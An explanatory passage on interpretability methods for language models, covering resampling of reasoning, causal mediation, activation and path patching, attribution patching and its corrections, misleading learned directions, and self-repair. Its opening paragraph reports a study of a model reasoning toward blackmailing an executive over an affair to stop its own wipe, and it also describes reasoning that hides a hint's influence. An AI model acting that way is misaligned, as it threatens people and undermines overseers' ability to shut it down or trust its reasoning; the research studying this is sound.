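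They call this a null finding, not proof that self-preservation plays no role. The motive may still matter, because removing a sentence from the reasoning leaves the emails about the wipe in the prompt, along with the instruction to consider the model's ability to continue pursuing its goals, and these may be enough to supply the motive. Sentences labelled as planning can also reflect self-preservation. One example is a plan to expose the affair unless the executive "cancels the wipe", which aims at survival without saying so. The measure also loses some of the benefit of randomisation, because continuations in which an idea never returns may differ from the others in more than that idea.

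Resampling can also trace how a feature of the prompt affects an answer when the reasoning never mentions that feature. Macar and colleagues gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint that a professor favoured a particular wrong answer. For each of 40 questions on which the hint worked, they selected a piece of reasoning that ended in the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They copied the first few sentences into a prompt without the hint, let the model continue 100 times, and repeated this with more and more of the reasoning. The share of hinted answers usually rose gradually. The hint seems to have influenced many small choices along the way, such as which facts to recall and whether to reconsider, so a reader could not have picked out a single sentence as the false one.

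They found a similar pattern in hiring. Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, judged each of eight CVs under names typical of different ethnic groups and genders. Its reasoning contained different kinds of sentences for different candidates, and these differences tended to match the bias in its decisions. On average, they accounted for 77.5% of the difference in interview offers between Black women and White men. That figure comes from a regression on the reasoning as the model wrote it, not from resampling, and it was statistically significant for only five of the eight CVs.

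## Intervening on internal activations

Changing a prompt or a line of reasoning can show that it affects the output, but not which parts of the network are responsible for the effect. To find those parts, researchers keep the text the same and overwrite activations. The idea comes from mediation analysis in medicine. A drug may act on a disease directly but also give patients headaches. If they take aspirin for the headaches, and the aspirin also affects the disease, then the drug has an indirect effect through the aspirin, which is called the mediator. Mediation analysis separates this indirect effect from the rest of the drug's effect.

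### Total, direct and indirect effects

*Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) applied this method to gender bias in GPT-2, an older OpenAI model. After "The nurse said that", the model gave "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a he-to-she ratio of 0.14. After "The man said that", the probabilities were 31.5% and 2.4%, a ratio of 13.1. The cause is the change from "nurse" to "man", the outcome is the ratio, and the mediator can be any neuron at the position of that word.

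Let $x$ be the "nurse" prompt and $x'$ the "man" prompt, and let $z$ and $z'$ be the values that the neuron normally takes on each. If $y(x, z)$ is the ratio when the model reads $x$ and the neuron has the value $z$, the total, natural direct and natural indirect effects are

$$\text{TE} = \frac{y(x', z')}{y(x, z)} - 1, \qquad \text{NDE} = \frac{y(x', z)}{y(x, z)} - 1, \qquad \text{NIE} = \frac{y(x, z')}{y(x, z)} - 1$$

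The total effect is what an ordinary edit of the prompt measures, here about 93. To measure the direct effect, a researcher changes the word but keeps the neuron at its "nurse" value. To measure the indirect effect, she keeps the word "nurse" and gives the neuron its "man" value. The direct and indirect effects add up to the total only if changing the neuron has the same effect whichever word the model reads. Otherwise they miss it by

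$$\text{TE} - \text{NDE} - \text{NIE} = \frac{y(x', z') - y(x', z) - y(x, z') + y(x, z)}{y(x, z)}$$

The numerator has the same form as the interaction between "not" and "bad".

Vig and colleagues studied neurons using 2,873 sentences about professions. They studied attention heads using prompts such as "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she", changing "she" to "he". The interaction term was small for the heads, which they found surprising in such a nonlinear model. The effects of changing single heads also added up to nearly the effect of changing all the heads together, and in GPT-2 small, changing 10 of the 144 heads was enough to match that full effect.

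The results for neurons were different. In GPT-2 small, the indirect effects of single neurons summed to 4.0, while changing all of them at once had an effect of 112.3. The joint effect equals the total effect by definition, because replacing every neuron at the word's position amounts to replacing the word. Vig and colleagues conclude that neurons reinforce each other, but part of the gap comes from measuring effects as a ratio of probabilities. Suppose two neurons each add 1 to the logit difference between "he" and "she". Each alone multiplies the ratio by 2.7, an effect of 1.7, and both together multiply it by 7.4, an effect of 6.4. The joint effect is almost twice the sum, even though the contributions to the logits add up exactly. Vig and colleagues got similar results with other measures, but those also compare probabilities instead of logits.

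### Patching one run into another

Measuring an indirect effect means copying an activation from one run into another, which is activation patching. A standard example comes from Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, who studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The procedure has three steps, here with invented numbers:

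1. In the clean run, the model reads this sentence and a program saves its activations. The logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John" is 3.
2. In the corrupted run, the model reads the same sentence with "Mary gave a drink to" at the end. The right answer is now "John", and the logit difference is −2.
3. In the patched run, the model reads the corrupted sentence again, but the program overwrites one activation, such as the output of one attention head at the last token, with its value from the clean run. The later layers recompute, and the logit difference is 1.

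The patch has restored 60% of the difference between the two runs:

$$\frac{1 - (-2)}{3 - (-2)} = \frac{3}{5} = 60\%$$

Repeating the third step for every head, layer and position shows where restoring a single activation brings back the answer. The two sentences should have the same number of tokens, so that each position in one run has a counterpart in the other. In the real experiment, GPT-2 small had an average logit difference of 3.56 over 100,000 such sentences and gave the right name the higher logit in 99.3% of them.

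The percentage depends on the measure. If we instead use the probability of "Mary" given that the answer is one of the two names, the three runs give 0.95, 0.12 and 0.73, and the same patch restores 73%. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, prefer the logit difference because components add their outputs to the residual stream, so their contributions to the logits roughly add up. They warn, however, that a patch can raise the logit difference by damaging the model. If a patch left the model with no preference between the names, the difference would rise from −2 to 0, which would count as restoring 40%. Looking at the two logits separately reveals such cases.

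### Restoring an answer and breaking it

A researcher can also patch in the opposite direction, copying a corrupted activation into the clean run. Heimersheim and Nanda call this noising, and it tests whether the activation is necessary to maintain the behaviour. They use denoising for copying a clean activation into the corrupted run, which tests whether the activation is sufficient to restore the behaviour.

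The two directions can give opposite results for the same component. Suppose that components A and B both feed into C, which produces the answer:

| | Denoising A alone | Noising A alone |
|---|---|---|
| C needs both A and B | no effect | breaks the answer |
| C needs only one of them | restores the answer | no effect |

Noising applies the but-for test to a component, so it misses redundant components, just as deleting one phrase at a time misses redundant phrases. Denoising finds redundant components but misses components that work only in combination.

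Denoising also needs care because a successful patch shows only that the information needed for the answer has reached the patched activation, and the model may have computed it earlier. In an invented example by Heimersheim and Nanda, a model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the two words together. Restoring only the neuron restores "Prize", because its saved value already reflects the head's output and the word "Peace". Restoring only the head does nothing if "Peace" is still corrupted. In the extreme case, copying the whole residual stream at the last token after the last layer restores 100% of any answer in any model.

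### Patching explains a difference between two prompts

If an activation is the same in both runs, patching it changes nothing, however much the model depends on it. Patching therefore explains only the difference between the two prompts. For "The Colosseum is in", Heimersheim and Nanda suggest patching from "The Louvre is in" to find the parts that deal with the landmark, and from the Italian "Il Colosseo è dentro" to find the parts that record the language. Neither comparison would find a component that recognises statements about places, because all three prompts are of that kind.

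The sentence about Mary and John offers several contrasts:

| Names in the second prompt | What differs from "Mary and John … John" |
|---|---|
| Mary and John … Mary | the recipient's name and its position |
| John and Mary … Mary | the recipient's name, but not its position |
| Mary and John … Alice | whether a name is repeated |
| Alice and Bob … Charlie | everything about the names |

Suppose that one head's output causes later heads to copy the first of the two names. If the second prompt is "John and Mary … Mary", the recipient is again the first name, so the head produces the same signal in both runs. Patching it has no effect, even though the answer depends on it. None of the four contrasts would reveal how the model predicts that a name should come next.

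Activation patching has the same limits as the edit that created the second prompt. If the edit makes the sentence ungrammatical, patching will partly locate the model's reaction to bad grammar. If the edit changes both the wording and the meaning, patching will locate components that respond to either. In the question "How do I kill a frozen process?", replacing "kill" with "terminate" may lead to different components than replacing it with "start", just as the two replacements may lead to different answers about the word's effect. If the edit doesn't change the output, there is no difference to restore, and calculating the percentage restored would require dividing by zero.

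Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024), in *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, describe such interventions as precise but incomplete, because they find components that respond to the chosen contrast and miss others that the task needs. Other interventions make a different trade. All of them can be written as adding a vector to the activation $a$:

| Intervention | Vector added | What the model's normal activation is compared with |
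|---|---|---|
| Activation patching | $a' - a$ | its value on another prompt |
| Zero ablation | $-a$ | no output from the component |
| Mean ablation | $\bar{a} - a$ | its average over chosen texts |
| Steering | $\alpha v$ | the same activation with more or less of a concept |

Zero ablation needs no second prompt and removes everything the component contributes, including information that a pair of prompts would share. It can therefore find components that patching misses, but a drop in performance does not show which of the removed information mattered. Mueller and colleagues give the example of a neuron that detects the word "dog". Ablating it may make the verb "is" less likely after a singular subject, but we would learn little about how the model handles grammar in general. Zero is also an arbitrary value, and later components may rely on the activation's usual level. Wang and colleagues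 found the results of zero ablation noisy.

Mean ablation keeps an activation's usual level and removes what varies across the texts used to compute the average, so choosing those texts is another way of choosing a contrast. Wang and colleagues averaged over sentences with three unrelated names. If they had averaged over sentences like the original, the average would still have contained the information that a name is repeated, because they all repeat one.

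In steering, the researcher starts from a concept instead of a component. They choose a direction $v$ in activation space for that concept and a strength $\alpha$, then replace the activation $a$ with $a + \alpha v$ while the model runs. A common way to find $v$ is to subtract the average activation on prompts without the concept from the average on prompts with it. Some researchers instead take $v$ from a classifier, or from a network trained to split activations into many separate concepts. Mueller and colleagues mention experiments with directions for concepts as specific as the Golden Gate Bridge.

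Steering can be applied to any prompt, but a direction found by subtraction can include unintended differences between the two sets of prompts used to find it. If the prompts about danger were also longer, $v$ may partly represent length. Steering also tests something different from patching. If adding a "danger" direction makes a model refuse, the concept can cause refusals. A better way to test whether it caused the refusal of a particular prompt is to remove the direction from that prompt's activations and see whether the model still refuses.

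### Paths and circuits

Overwriting a head's output changes what every later component reads. Path patching, which Wang and colleagues introduced, changes only what one chosen component reads. Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, extended it to any set of paths through a network. Take a network with two layers, $f_0$ and $f_1$, each of which adds its output to a running total:

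$$G(x) = f_1\big(f_0(x) + x\big) + f_0(x) + x$$

The input appears four times, once for each path to the output. If we give each copy its own label,

$$G = f_1\big(f_0(x_3) + x_2\big) + f_0(x_1) + x_0$$

we can set $x_3$ to the other prompt and leave the rest alone. This measures the effect that passes through both layers in turn. Ordinary patching of $f_0$ would change $x_1$ as well, so it could not distinguish an effect that needs $f_1$ from one that goes straight to the output.

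Wang and colleagues used path patching to work backwards from the logits. They first found three heads in layers 9 and 10 that directly favour the right name. These "name movers" attend to "Mary" from the last token and copy it. By path patching into the name movers' queries, they then found four heads that stop the name movers from attending to "John". Those four heads depend on others that detect the repeated name. The resulting circuit has 26 heads, including some that make the right answer less likely. It makes up 1.1% of the total when each head is counted separately at each token position.

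"Interpretability in the Wild" tested its circuit of 26 attention heads by replacing the outputs of all other heads with averages. The circuit did most of the task but failed the hardest tests for missing components. The experiments left the MLP layers intact throughout, and the model could not do the task without them, so the 26 heads are not a complete account. Some heads start copying the name only after a researcher disables the name movers, the heads that normally copy it. This self-repair can make important heads look unimportant.

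Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues measured how much the standard explanation of induction leaves out. In induction, a model that has read "Nathan" earlier in a text sees "N" and predicts "athan". According to the standard explanation, one head records which token came before each position, and a later head uses that record to find the earlier "N" and copy what followed it. In a small two-layer model reading ordinary web text, they replaced every input to the later heads that should not matter if this explanation is right. The explanation accounted for only 28.2% of the heads' effect on the model's predictions. Adding paths from the same tokens through other heads raised this to 48.6%. The explanation describes a real mechanism, but on ordinary text the heads use much more information than it includes.

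### Estimating patches from slopes

Each patch needs its own run of the model. For a prompt of 1,024 tokens in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, count 2.7 billion combinations of neuron and position. Attribution patching estimates all their effects from two forward runs and one backward pass. If $M(a)$ is the logit difference as a function of an activation, and $\delta$ is the change that the patch would make, then

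$$M(a + \delta) - M(a) \approx \nabla M(a) \cdot \delta$$

This is gradient times input, with an internal activation in place of a token's embedding and another prompt as the baseline. It assumes that the slope is constant from $a$ to $a + \delta$.

In the worked example, the patch raised the logit difference from −2 to 1, a change of 3. Suppose that the activation is a single number, that the patch moves it from 0 to 1, and that

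$$M(a) = -2 + a + 2a^2$$

The slope at 0 is 1, so attribution patching estimates a change of 1 and reports that the patch restores 20% instead of 60%.

Kramár and colleagues describe two ways in which the method misses important components. When an attention weight is close to 0 or 1, the slope of the softmax is close to zero, even if the patch would change the weight a lot. The method can also miss a component that has opposing effects by different routes. If a component adds 5 to the output directly and subtracts 4.5 through later layers, its true effect is 0.5, and overestimating the indirect part by 11% reduces the estimate almost to zero. They reduce the first problem by recomputing the attention weights exactly, and the second by blocking the gradient through one layer at a time. They then actually patch the highest-ranked components, which exposes overestimates but does not find components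 that the estimate ranked too low.

A paper from June 2026 corrects for curvature more generally. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, write the error as

$$M(a+\delta) - M(a) - \nabla M(a) \cdot \delta = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top} H \delta + \Phi(\delta)$$

where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of $M$, and $\Phi$ is a remainder that shrinks with the cube of the patch's size. Their correction adds the term with $H$ to the estimate. In the example, the second derivative is 4, so the correction is 2 and the new estimate is exactly 3. They found that most of the error comes from the way the rest of the network responds, and that the curvature of the patched component itself does not predict it.

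The correction can also overshoot. Suppose $M(a) = -2 + a + 6a^2 - 4a^3$, which again rises from −2 to 1. The uncorrected estimate is still 1, but the corrected one is 7, which is further from the true value of 3. Zhang and Wang therefore split the patch into $K$ equal steps and correct each one, so the bound on the error shrinks with $1/K^2$. Two steps give an estimate of 4, and five steps give 3.16.

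They compared these estimates with the measured effects of patching attention heads. The table gives the average error for the five heads with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of effects. "Names" refers to sentences like the one about Mary and John, and "facts" to recalling a fact when a random token replaces one token of the prompt.

| Model and task | Attribution patching | Corrected, one step | Corrected, five steps |
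|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.7 | 43.2 | 40.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53.2 | 50.5 | 48.7 |

As in the cubic example, a single correction increased the error on Pythia-410M, from 22% to 47%. On factual recall, even five steps removed little of the error.

Zhang and Wang also propose a warning score for unreliable estimates, calculated by dividing the size of the correction by the size of the original estimate. In GPT-2, one head that detects repeated names ranked 7th by real patching but 27th by attribution patching. Its warning score was 1.32, far above their threshold of 0.3, and the correction moved it up to 12th. On Pythia-410M, scores above the threshold flagged 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half, but only 36% of all flagged estimates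 were that far off.

The correction is harder to justify using than the diagnosis. Both the correction and the warning score take a forward run and two backward passes for each component. Actually patching the same component takes one forward run and has no error, so it seems to be the better way to check a doubtful head. Zhang and Wang also mention a newer method that uses a few real patches to correct the remaining estimates.

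### Ranking components together

Patching single components, even exactly, does not show what a group of them does, and $n$ components have $2^n$ subsets. *Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, September 2026) introduces a method that learns a ranking in which the top components work well as a group at any size. The name refers to Russian nesting dolls, since the top ten components include the top five.

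Training starts with a score of zero for every component. At each step, the program draws a pair of prompts and a random budget $k$, then turns the scores into weights $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 that add up to $k$. Each component's output becomes a mixture:

$$\alpha \times (\text{its own output}) + (1 - \alpha) \times (\text{its value on the other prompt})$$

The program measures how well the model still gives its original answer and adjusts the scores by gradient descent. Because all the components change together, the scores can reflect interactions that patching one component at a time would miss. Arora and colleagues prove that a single training step gives, on average, a version of integrated gradients, so the method's advantage comes from the later steps.

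The method came first on the leaderboard of the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which tests circuits in four models, with a score of 5.6 against 1.95 for the runner-up. The score averages the share of the logit difference that circuits of various sizes restore, so circuits that behaved exactly like the full model would score about 1. In the example of Mary and John, restoring 560% would mean a logit difference of 26 instead of 3. A circuit can exceed 100% by leaving out the heads that push against the right answer, so a high score can come partly from exaggerating the model's behaviour.

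Arora and colleagues recognise this problem and also measure how often small circuits still prefer the right answer. Their method and integrated gradients score similarly on this measure, and which one does better depends on the kind of component.

Arora and colleagues also argue that the impossibility theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues does not apply, because their own method learns to rank components for a stated goal instead of assigning scores that must add up to a total. This fits the advice to define the question first. However, the ranking still depends on pairs of prompts. It also describes a whole data set, so a highly ranked component may have played no part in the answer to a particular prompt. Arora and colleagues applied the method to weights as well, to find which fine-tuning changes were responsible for behaviours such as refusal.

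### Locating an effect

Editing the prompt measures the total effect, which, as Mueller and colleagues note, does not identify any particular component as responsible. Patching can trace the effect through the network. In one experiment, researchers run GPT-2 small on the corrupted sentence about Mary and John and restore the residual stream one layer and position at a time. In early layers, restoring the stream affects the answer only at the third name, which differs between the prompts. Around layers 7 and 8, the effect moves to the last token, and restoring the stream there in later layers brings back the answer. Editing the text could not reveal this shift, because it changes the stream at the third name from the start.

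The sweep shows where the information about the third name is, but not what form it takes. The heads in layers 7 and 8 might pass on the name "John", the fact that it is repeated, or the position where it first appeared. Contrasts that change one of these and keep the others, like those in the table of names, can help distinguish these possibilities.

Internal interventions can also distinguish overdetermination from pre-emption, which experiments on the prompt alone cannot do. In the example of the hot-wired car and the forged cheque, both models still refuse without the car request, so its total effect is zero in both. If the researcher removes the car request and holds the cheque detector at its value from the original run, the model with pre-emption answers and the other still refuses. The car request therefore has a direct effect on the refusal only in the model with pre-emption. To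 run this test, the researcher must already have found the cheque detector.

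## When an internal intervention misleads

A patch can have a large, repeatable effect and still misrepresent how the model computes an answer without the patch. It may put the model in a state that the model never reaches on its own, or activate a part of the network that is normally idle. Other parts of the network may also compensate for the patch and mask some of its effect.

### States outside the normal range

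Activation patching copies values that the model really computed, so one might expect the patched state to be realistic. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, prove that it often isn't. Suppose that a layer has two neurons, and that its states on all inputs of one kind fill a disc of radius $r$ around a centre $c$. Take two states inside the disc, $c + u$ and $c + v$, and copy the first neuron's value from the first state into the second. The patched state $\hat{h}$ then satisfies

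$$\hat{h} - c = (u_1, v_2), \qquad \|\hat{h} - c\|^2 = u_1^2 + v_2^2$$

The patched state $(u_1, v_2)$ lies outside the disc whenever $u_1^2 + v_2^2 > r^2$. For example, if $u = (r, 0)$ and $v = (0, r)$, the patched state is $r\sqrt{2}$ from the centre, 41% beyond the edge. Each neuron's value occurs in normal runs, but the two values never occur together. Patching avoids this problem only if the states the model reaches form a box with sides parallel to the neurons' axes, so patching enough pairs of states will almost always produce some that the model does not reach.

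Grant and colleagues also found such states in practice. They tested three common methods: adding the difference between two average activations, replacing activations with the output of a network that splits them into separate concepts, and distributed alignment search (DAS). DAS trains directions in activation space so that patching along them produces the answer the researcher expects. For all three methods, the difference between altered and natural activations was larger than the difference between two samples of natural activations.

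Such a difference does no harm if it has no effect on what the later layers compute. For example, if the next step multiplies the state by a matrix $W$, and the patch adds a vector $v$ with $Wv = 0$, the result is the same as without $v$. Whether a difference is harmless also depends on the claim. A change that a later layer cancels may still undermine a claim about the layers in between, though not one about the output.

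The harmful case, which Grant and colleagues call pernicious, is a patch that activates a hidden pathway, meaning a unit or circuit that is silent on all natural inputs of the relevant kind. They give an example with four input numbers and three units. The network answers A if the sum of the units' outputs is positive. Its natural states are (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0) for class A, and (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1) for class B. The difference between the class averages is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). Adding it to the first B state gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), and the network now answers A, as the researcher hoped. But the third unit computes

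$$\max(0,\; x_1 + x_2 - x_3 - x_4)$$

which is zero for all four natural states and 0.5 for the patched one. The other two units output zero, so the answer A comes entirely from a unit that never contributes to a normal answer. The same patch also turns the second B state into an A, but through the first unit, which is active for one of the natural A states. A success rate of 100% would hide the difference between these two cases.

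One control is to move the patched state to the nearest mixture of natural A states and check whether the effect remains. Here that mixture is the midpoint of the two A states, (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), for which all three units output zero, so the effect disappears. The control is too strict in this example because it also removes the effect on the second B state, which came from an ordinary unit. The network never reaches the midpoint and does not classify it as A. Grant and colleagues also suggest recording which units the patch switches on, which separates the two cases better.

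A patch can also look harmless on the prompts a researcher tests but change the output on others. In an extended version of the example, the third unit and a signal from the context both feed a third answer, C. After the patch, the network answers A when the signal is below 0.75 and C when it is above. Without the patch, it never answers C when the signal is below 1. Researchers can check for this by repeating the patch in many contexts, though they can't test them all.

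To keep patched states realistic from the start, Grant and colleagues add a penalty to the training of DAS. For each patch, they average natural states that already have the values the patch is meant to produce. If $h_{CL}$ is this average, the penalty is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\|\hat{h} - h_{CL}\|^2 - \tfrac{1}{2}\cos(\hat{h}, h_{CL})$$

In a 7-billion-parameter model based on Llama, a small weight on this penalty brought the patched states closer to the natural ones without making the patches less successful. Grant and colleagues also trained on a version of the penalty alone, in a small artificial task with ten classes. The distance between patched and natural states fell from 0.032 to 0.007, while the success rate stayed above 99%. The directions also worked better on classes left out of training. A smaller distance makes a hidden pathway less likely but does not exclude one. Grant and colleagues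 have no general test for telling harmful differences from harmless ones.

### Directions that switch on a dormant pathway

When a researcher patches along a direction instead of replacing a whole activation, the patch can create an effect that the whole activation does not have. If $a$ is the activation in the current run, $a'$ its value in the other run, and $d$ a direction of length 1, the patch replaces $a$ with

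$$a + \big(d \cdot a' - d \cdot a\big)\, d$$

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, illustrate the problem using a network that copies its input $x$ to its output. It has three neurons, with values $h = (x, 0, x)$, and its output is $0 \cdot h_1 + 2h_2 + h_3$. The first neuron is disconnected, meaning its value never affects the output. The second is dormant, meaning it would affect the output but is always zero. The third passes the input to the output. The table shows the result of patching from a run with input 5 into a run with input 1.

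| | $h_1$ | $h_2$ | $h_3$ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input 1, no patch | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Input 5, no patch | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Patch $h_3$ only | 1 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Patch along $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$ | 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 |

The last patch works as well as patching $h_3$, but it does not change $h_3$. The first neuron differs between the two runs, and because the patched direction combines the first two neurons, this difference moves the second neuron away from zero. Someone who saw only the outputs would conclude that the first two neurons carry the signal.

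Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 small, in the sentences about Mary and John. The model needs information about whether the repeated name came first or second, and heads in layers 7 and 8 pass it to the name movers in later layers. The MLP in layer 8 lies between these heads and the name movers, but it contributed very little in earlier experiments. Makelov and colleagues used DAS to find one direction for the order of the names in that MLP and another in the residual stream after layer 8. They then patched between sentences with the two names swapped. The table shows the percentage of the correct name's lead over the wrong name that each patch removed. At 100% the names are tied on average, and a negative number means the lead grew.

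| What they patched | MLP in layer 8 | Residual stream after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| The learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

Patching one direction in the MLP's 3,072-dimensional activation seemed to remove almost half the lead, while patching the whole activation slightly increased it. Most of the direction's effect also disappeared without its disconnected part, which cannot influence the output. In the residual stream, all three patches had similar effects. The main controls Makelov and colleagues propose are to compare the direction's effect with that of the whole activation and with that of the direction without its disconnected part. They also recommend searching in the residual stream, because every earlier component has to write to it, so no signal can bypass the patch.

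The researchers expect misleading directions to be common in MLPs. The MLP's 3,072 neurons write to a residual stream of only 768 dimensions, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the neurons' activations have no effect on the MLP's output. For any feature that passes through the layer, some direction within those dimensions will usually track it, and DAS can pair that direction with a dormant one. When they replaced the MLP's weights with random numbers, they found a direction with an even stronger effect.

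In GPT-2 XL, a larger version of the model, they also found directions that made it complete "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome". The effect disappeared when they removed the disconnected part of each direction, and patching the whole MLP activation did almost nothing. This helps explain why research on editing facts found that changing an MLP's weights can alter a fact even in layers that do not seem to store it.

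### Whether the effect is an illusion

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion". They argue that natural activations vary in directions that the next layer ignores, so even a good description of what a network represents will usually include a disconnected part. In their view, convincing cases of such effects in language models would be evidence of hidden causal structure and worth studying.

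They also argue that the control rejects correct answers. The direction of $h_3$ in the three-neuron network has a disconnected part, because raising $h_3$ by 2 and lowering $h_2$ by 1 leaves the output unchanged. Without that part, the direction becomes (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching along it changes the output from 1 to 1.8 instead of 5, which is 20% of the original effect.

This figure depends on leaving the remaining vector at its shortened length. Makelov and colleagues describe their control as patching along the line through that vector, which means stretching it to length 1. The direction of $h_3$ and the misleading direction then both keep their full effect, because a network with a single output has only one direction without a disconnected part. Without stretching, the misleading direction keeps 40% of its effect, more than the direction of $h_3$ does. The three-neuron network is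 therefore too simple for either form of the control to work, but its failure there is weak evidence about how it would perform on an MLP that writes to 768 dimensions.

Wu and colleagues have a stronger objection to the result in GPT-2 small. The MLP direction made the model choose the wrong name in only 4.2% of cases, which they interpret as a failure to find anything. They point out that a large percentage of the lead can still be a small effect if the lead is tiny. But the lead in these sentences averages about 3.5 logits, so 46.7% of it is roughly 1.6 logits. That is a real effect, and several components with effects of this size could together reverse the answer. In the experiment on facts, DAS trained each direction on a single pair of prompts, and Wu and colleagues object that such a direction may only return the second prompt's answer.

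Makelov and colleagues concede that the MLP might contain two real signals about the order of the names that normally cancel each other out. Patching along one direction would then change only one of them, while patching the whole MLP would change both. They find this unlikely because the same kind of direction appears in an MLP with random weights. The cancellation would also have to occur in every MLP between the heads that write the signal and the heads that use it. Atticus Geiger, who co-wrote the reply, is also a co-author of the conference version of their paper, *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and colleagues, 2024).

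The choice between these views matters less than it seems for explaining a particular output, because even if two signals cancel inside the MLP, later layers receive only the net result. Swapping the whole activation shows that this net result hardly depends on the order of the names. The 46.7% measures what the direction can make the model do, so it should not count as the MLP's contribution to the answer.

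### Why a learned part can exceed the whole

The learned direction in the residual stream also had a larger effect than the whole activation (140.7% against 123.6%), although Makelov and colleagues consider that direction faithful. In *Whose Effect Is It?* (November 2026), Tanyel and Ayvaz attribute such results to how researchers train the directions.

Let $\Delta$ be the difference between the activations in the two runs, and $w$ the gradient of the output with respect to the activation. For small changes, patching the whole activation changes the output by $w \cdot \Delta$, while patching along a direction $d$ changes it by

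$$e(d) = (w \cdot d)(d \cdot \Delta)$$

The effects of a complete set of perpendicular directions add up to the effect of the whole. One direction can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the others together push the output the opposite way.

Suppose $\Delta = (1, 0)$ and $w = (1, 1)$. Patching the whole activation has an effect of 1. Patching only along the direction halfway between $\Delta$ and $w$ has an effect of 1.207, and patching only along the perpendicular direction has an effect of −0.207. Patching along the halfway direction moves the state along the second coordinate, even though that coordinate is the same in both runs, and patching along the perpendicular direction moves it back. If $w$ is $(0, 1)$ instead, patching the whole activation has no effect, but patching along the halfway direction has an effect of 0.5. Makelov and colleagues describe this case, in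 which the first coordinate is disconnected and the second is dormant.

When all pairs of prompts share the same $w$, the largest effect of any direction, as a multiple of the whole effect, depends only on the angle $\theta$ between $w$ and the average $\Delta$:

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{1}{\cos\theta}\right)$$

In the models that Tanyel and Ayvaz measured, the median angle just before the output was 79.7°, which gives a factor of about 3.3.

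DAS usually trains its direction to make the desired answer as probable as possible, so it favours directions with large effects. Tanyel and Ayvaz tested this in 14 models on the last activation before the output. Patching that whole activation has the same effect as replacing the entire prompt, so any larger effect must come from the choice of direction. Across models, the median effect of DAS was 1.64 to 3.00 times that of replacing the prompt. When they trained the same initial directions to match the effect of replacing the prompt instead, the median effect was within 3% of that target.

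Tanyel and Ayvaz also compared patching the whole activation with patching only the direction learned by DAS, at 18,221 combinations of layer and sentence region in six small models. DAS had a significantly larger effect at 16,489 of them. For example, at the word "cherished" in a film review, in layer 10 of Qwen2.5-0.5B, patching the whole activation had 9% of the effect of replacing the review, and DAS had 86%. When they held all later attention weights at their original values, the effect of DAS fell to 9%, so the learned direction had worked mainly by changing those weights. A DAS patch from a negative review raised the last word's attention to "cherished", while patching the whole activation left it about the same.

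DAS changed the output at 4,300 combinations where patching the whole activation had no detectable positive effect, whether the researchers patched it alone or along with another region of the sentence. Most of these changes were small, and the median was 4% of the effect of replacing the prompt. Someone mapping the computation with DAS alone would still mark those places as part of it.

Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend reporting the effect of intervening on the whole activation alongside the effect of every learned intervention. If the learned intervention has a larger effect, the excess is not further evidence about that place in the model. If intervening on the whole activation has no effect, the learned intervention's effect is not evidence that the model uses that place. The comparison needs no training and takes only a few runs.

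The comparison measures the size of an effect and cannot show whether a direction represents the right concept. A direction trained to match the effect of the whole activation will pass this test whether or not the model uses that direction. Tanyel and Ayvaz also note that the comparison does not settle the argument over illusions. The formulas describe the last activation well but are only approximate inside the network, where much of the excess comes from changes in attention.

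### Components that make up for a loss

Intervening along a learned direction can make part of a network look more important than it is, while ablating a part can make it look less important. In GPT-2 small, for example, other attention heads take over when a researcher disables the name mover heads.

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) gave factual prompts, such as one about which sport Honus Wagner played, to a 7-billion-parameter version of Google DeepMind's Chinchilla. They measured each layer's importance in two ways. The direct effect is what a layer's output adds directly to the logit of the most likely next token. The ablation effect is the drop in that logit after replacing the layer's output with its output on another prompt. They expected the ablation effect to be larger, since ablation also disrupts the later layers that use the output, but in most layers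 it was smaller.

In the examples McGrath and colleagues examined, when they removed the output of attention layer 18, attention layer 20 contributed more. Some late MLPs, which normally lower the logit of the top token, also lowered it less. These changes compensated only partially for the removal. The researchers named the effect after the Hydra, the monster that grows new heads when someone cuts one off.

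Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measure it as

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}$$

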